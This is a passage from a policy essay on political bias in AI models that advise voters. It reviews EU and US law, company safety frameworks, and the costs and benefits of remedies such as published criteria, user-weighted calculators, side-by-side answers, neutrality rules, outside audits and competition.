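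A traditional questionnaire with a fixed formula is not an AI system under the draft, so the high-risk duties would not apply to it. This makes some sense, because outsiders can check a published formula. But smartvote's old distance measure favoured candidates who gave mild answers, and candidates could exploit that without AI.

None of these duties applies yet. Euronews (2025) reported that they would begin in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them, and the Council gave its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). They will now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI built into other products. Both dates fall after France's presidential election in the spring of 2027. The Commission plans to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026, so the treatment of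 general assistants may still change.

### Rules for platforms and political advertising

The Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections. On 10 November 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on new election guidelines under the Act, focusing on generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026). The Act's duties cover AI features inside these services, such as a summary at the top of search results. They apply to a stand-alone assistant only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, the law would require the provider to manage the risk of tilted recommendations without defining an untilted one.

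EU rules on political advertising require advertisers to label their advertisements and name the sponsor. When they use personal data to target people, they must also explain the main reasons someone is seeing the advertisement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but they recommend it as a model because it lets people see who is trying to influence them and how. Similar rules for chatbots would help if a party paid for a better ranking, but not if a provider favoured a party for its own reasons without being paid.

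### Free speech and company rules in the United States

A US law requiring assistants to treat parties equally would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority wrote that the government may not interfere with how platforms select and arrange posts just to create what it considers a better balance. Neither case concerned AI-written answers, which courts might treat differently. A rule against fraud or undisclosed paid rankings would be easier to defend than a rule about balance.

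The federal government can also influence AI providers as a customer. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe President Trump's executive order against "woke AI" in government, and cite a report that companies selling AI to federal agencies will have to measure the political bias of their products. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was emphasising Claude's neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign. If a government can decide which answers count as biased, it has some of the same power that critics worry about providers having.

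Companies also have safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, leaving it to the company's usage policies and rules for how models behave. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. This means the ability to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm.

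Neither approach deals directly with the tilts discussed here. A provider that wanted to favour a party could have an ordinary model put that party first, and would not need an unusually manipulative one. A company's own framework is also a weak safeguard against the company, because its managers can rewrite it.

### What each remedy would cost

The table gives a rough assessment of each remedy against the three sources of tilt.

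| Remedy | Deliberate tilt by the provider | Pages planted by outsiders | Accidental tilt from training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Helps if the provider follows them | Little help | Exposes bad rules, not hidden leanings | Easier to game |
| Weights set by the user | Prevents tilting through the weights | No help | Prevents tilting through the weights | Time and effort |
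| Several answers side by side | Helps if the providers differ | Helps if the sources differ | Helps if the errors differ | More to read |
| Neutrality rules | Help if someone enforces them | Help only if they cover sources | Help if someone tests for it | Somebody must define neutrality |
| Access for auditors | Strong | Fairly strong | Strong | Privacy, and trust in the auditors |
| Competition | Helps if users notice | Little help | Helps if users notice | May reward agreeable bias |

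Published criteria are most useful when a formula produces the recommendation. Training can lead a language model to depart from its instructions, so publishing the instructions reveals only part of what determines its answer. Publishing them would still have made the changes to Grok easier to trace. However, candidates can use published criteria to improve their scores without changing their policies.

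An assistant could explain the issues, ask the voter how much each one matters to her, and pass her answers to a public calculator that ranks the parties by formula. She could then double the weight on immigration and see whether Party B overtook Party A. The wording of the questions and the parties' listed positions could still be slanted, but outsiders could check both. Like Koralus's questioning tutor, this design takes more of the voter's time.

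Seeing several answers side by side takes less effort and makes it harder for one favourite to dominate. Alternating the results removed the effect of biased rankings in one of Epstein's search experiments. But comparing answers offers only weak protection if the assistants rely on the same sources. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business suggests companies could offer several models with different political outlooks, so that no company would seem to dictate values to everyone. Voters would then have to choose an outlook before they got any advice, and many would probably choose the one they already had.

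A neutrality rule has to define neutrality. If companies write the definition, they grade their own work, as OpenAI does when it compares ChatGPT's answers to about 500 questions with standards from its own rulebook. If governments write it, the party in power can call unwelcome facts biased.

The public could also judge whether models are slanted. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans. Agreement across parties is a useful test of tone, but a majority can be wrong about facts, and few people would notice if an answer left out a minor candidate. The political economist Andrew Hall, who worked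 on this research, warns in the Stanford article that a neutral stance can itself favour the status quo.

*AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers. If so, competition gives providers a commercial reason to reduce any bias that users can see. But the participants compared answers side by side, which voters rarely do, so providers would face much less pressure to reduce a slant that shows only in comparison.

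Giving auditors access would be the most direct way to detect hidden tilts, whatever their source. A provider could report how often its assistant recommended each party, broken down by version and date, without handing over any conversations. It could also keep old versions so that auditors could test them after an election. Totals alone would not prove a tilt, because one assistant's users may be more conservative than another's. Auditors would therefore also need to put their own test questions to each version. Reports on small contests would need special care, since a count of three requests about a county judge might reveal who had asked.

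Audit results can also depend on who chooses the auditors. Anthropic is working with three outside organisations on a review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. Voluntary reviews can find mistakes that a company wants to fix, but a company with something to hide could restrict or decline them. A legal right of access would solve that problem, but it would also give the body that appoints the auditors some influence over what they look for.

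If an auditor found a tilt in an AI system's answers a week before an election, the provider could change the system's instructions within hours, but it might dispute the finding or overcorrect and create a new tilt. A regulator with the power to order quick changes could prevent a delay, but a partisan regulator could use that power to tilt the answers itself. A safer rule would let the regulator require the provider to publish the auditor's evidence and its own reply immediately, while only a court could order changes to the answers. Corrections would take longer, but voters could take the dispute into account before relying on the advice.
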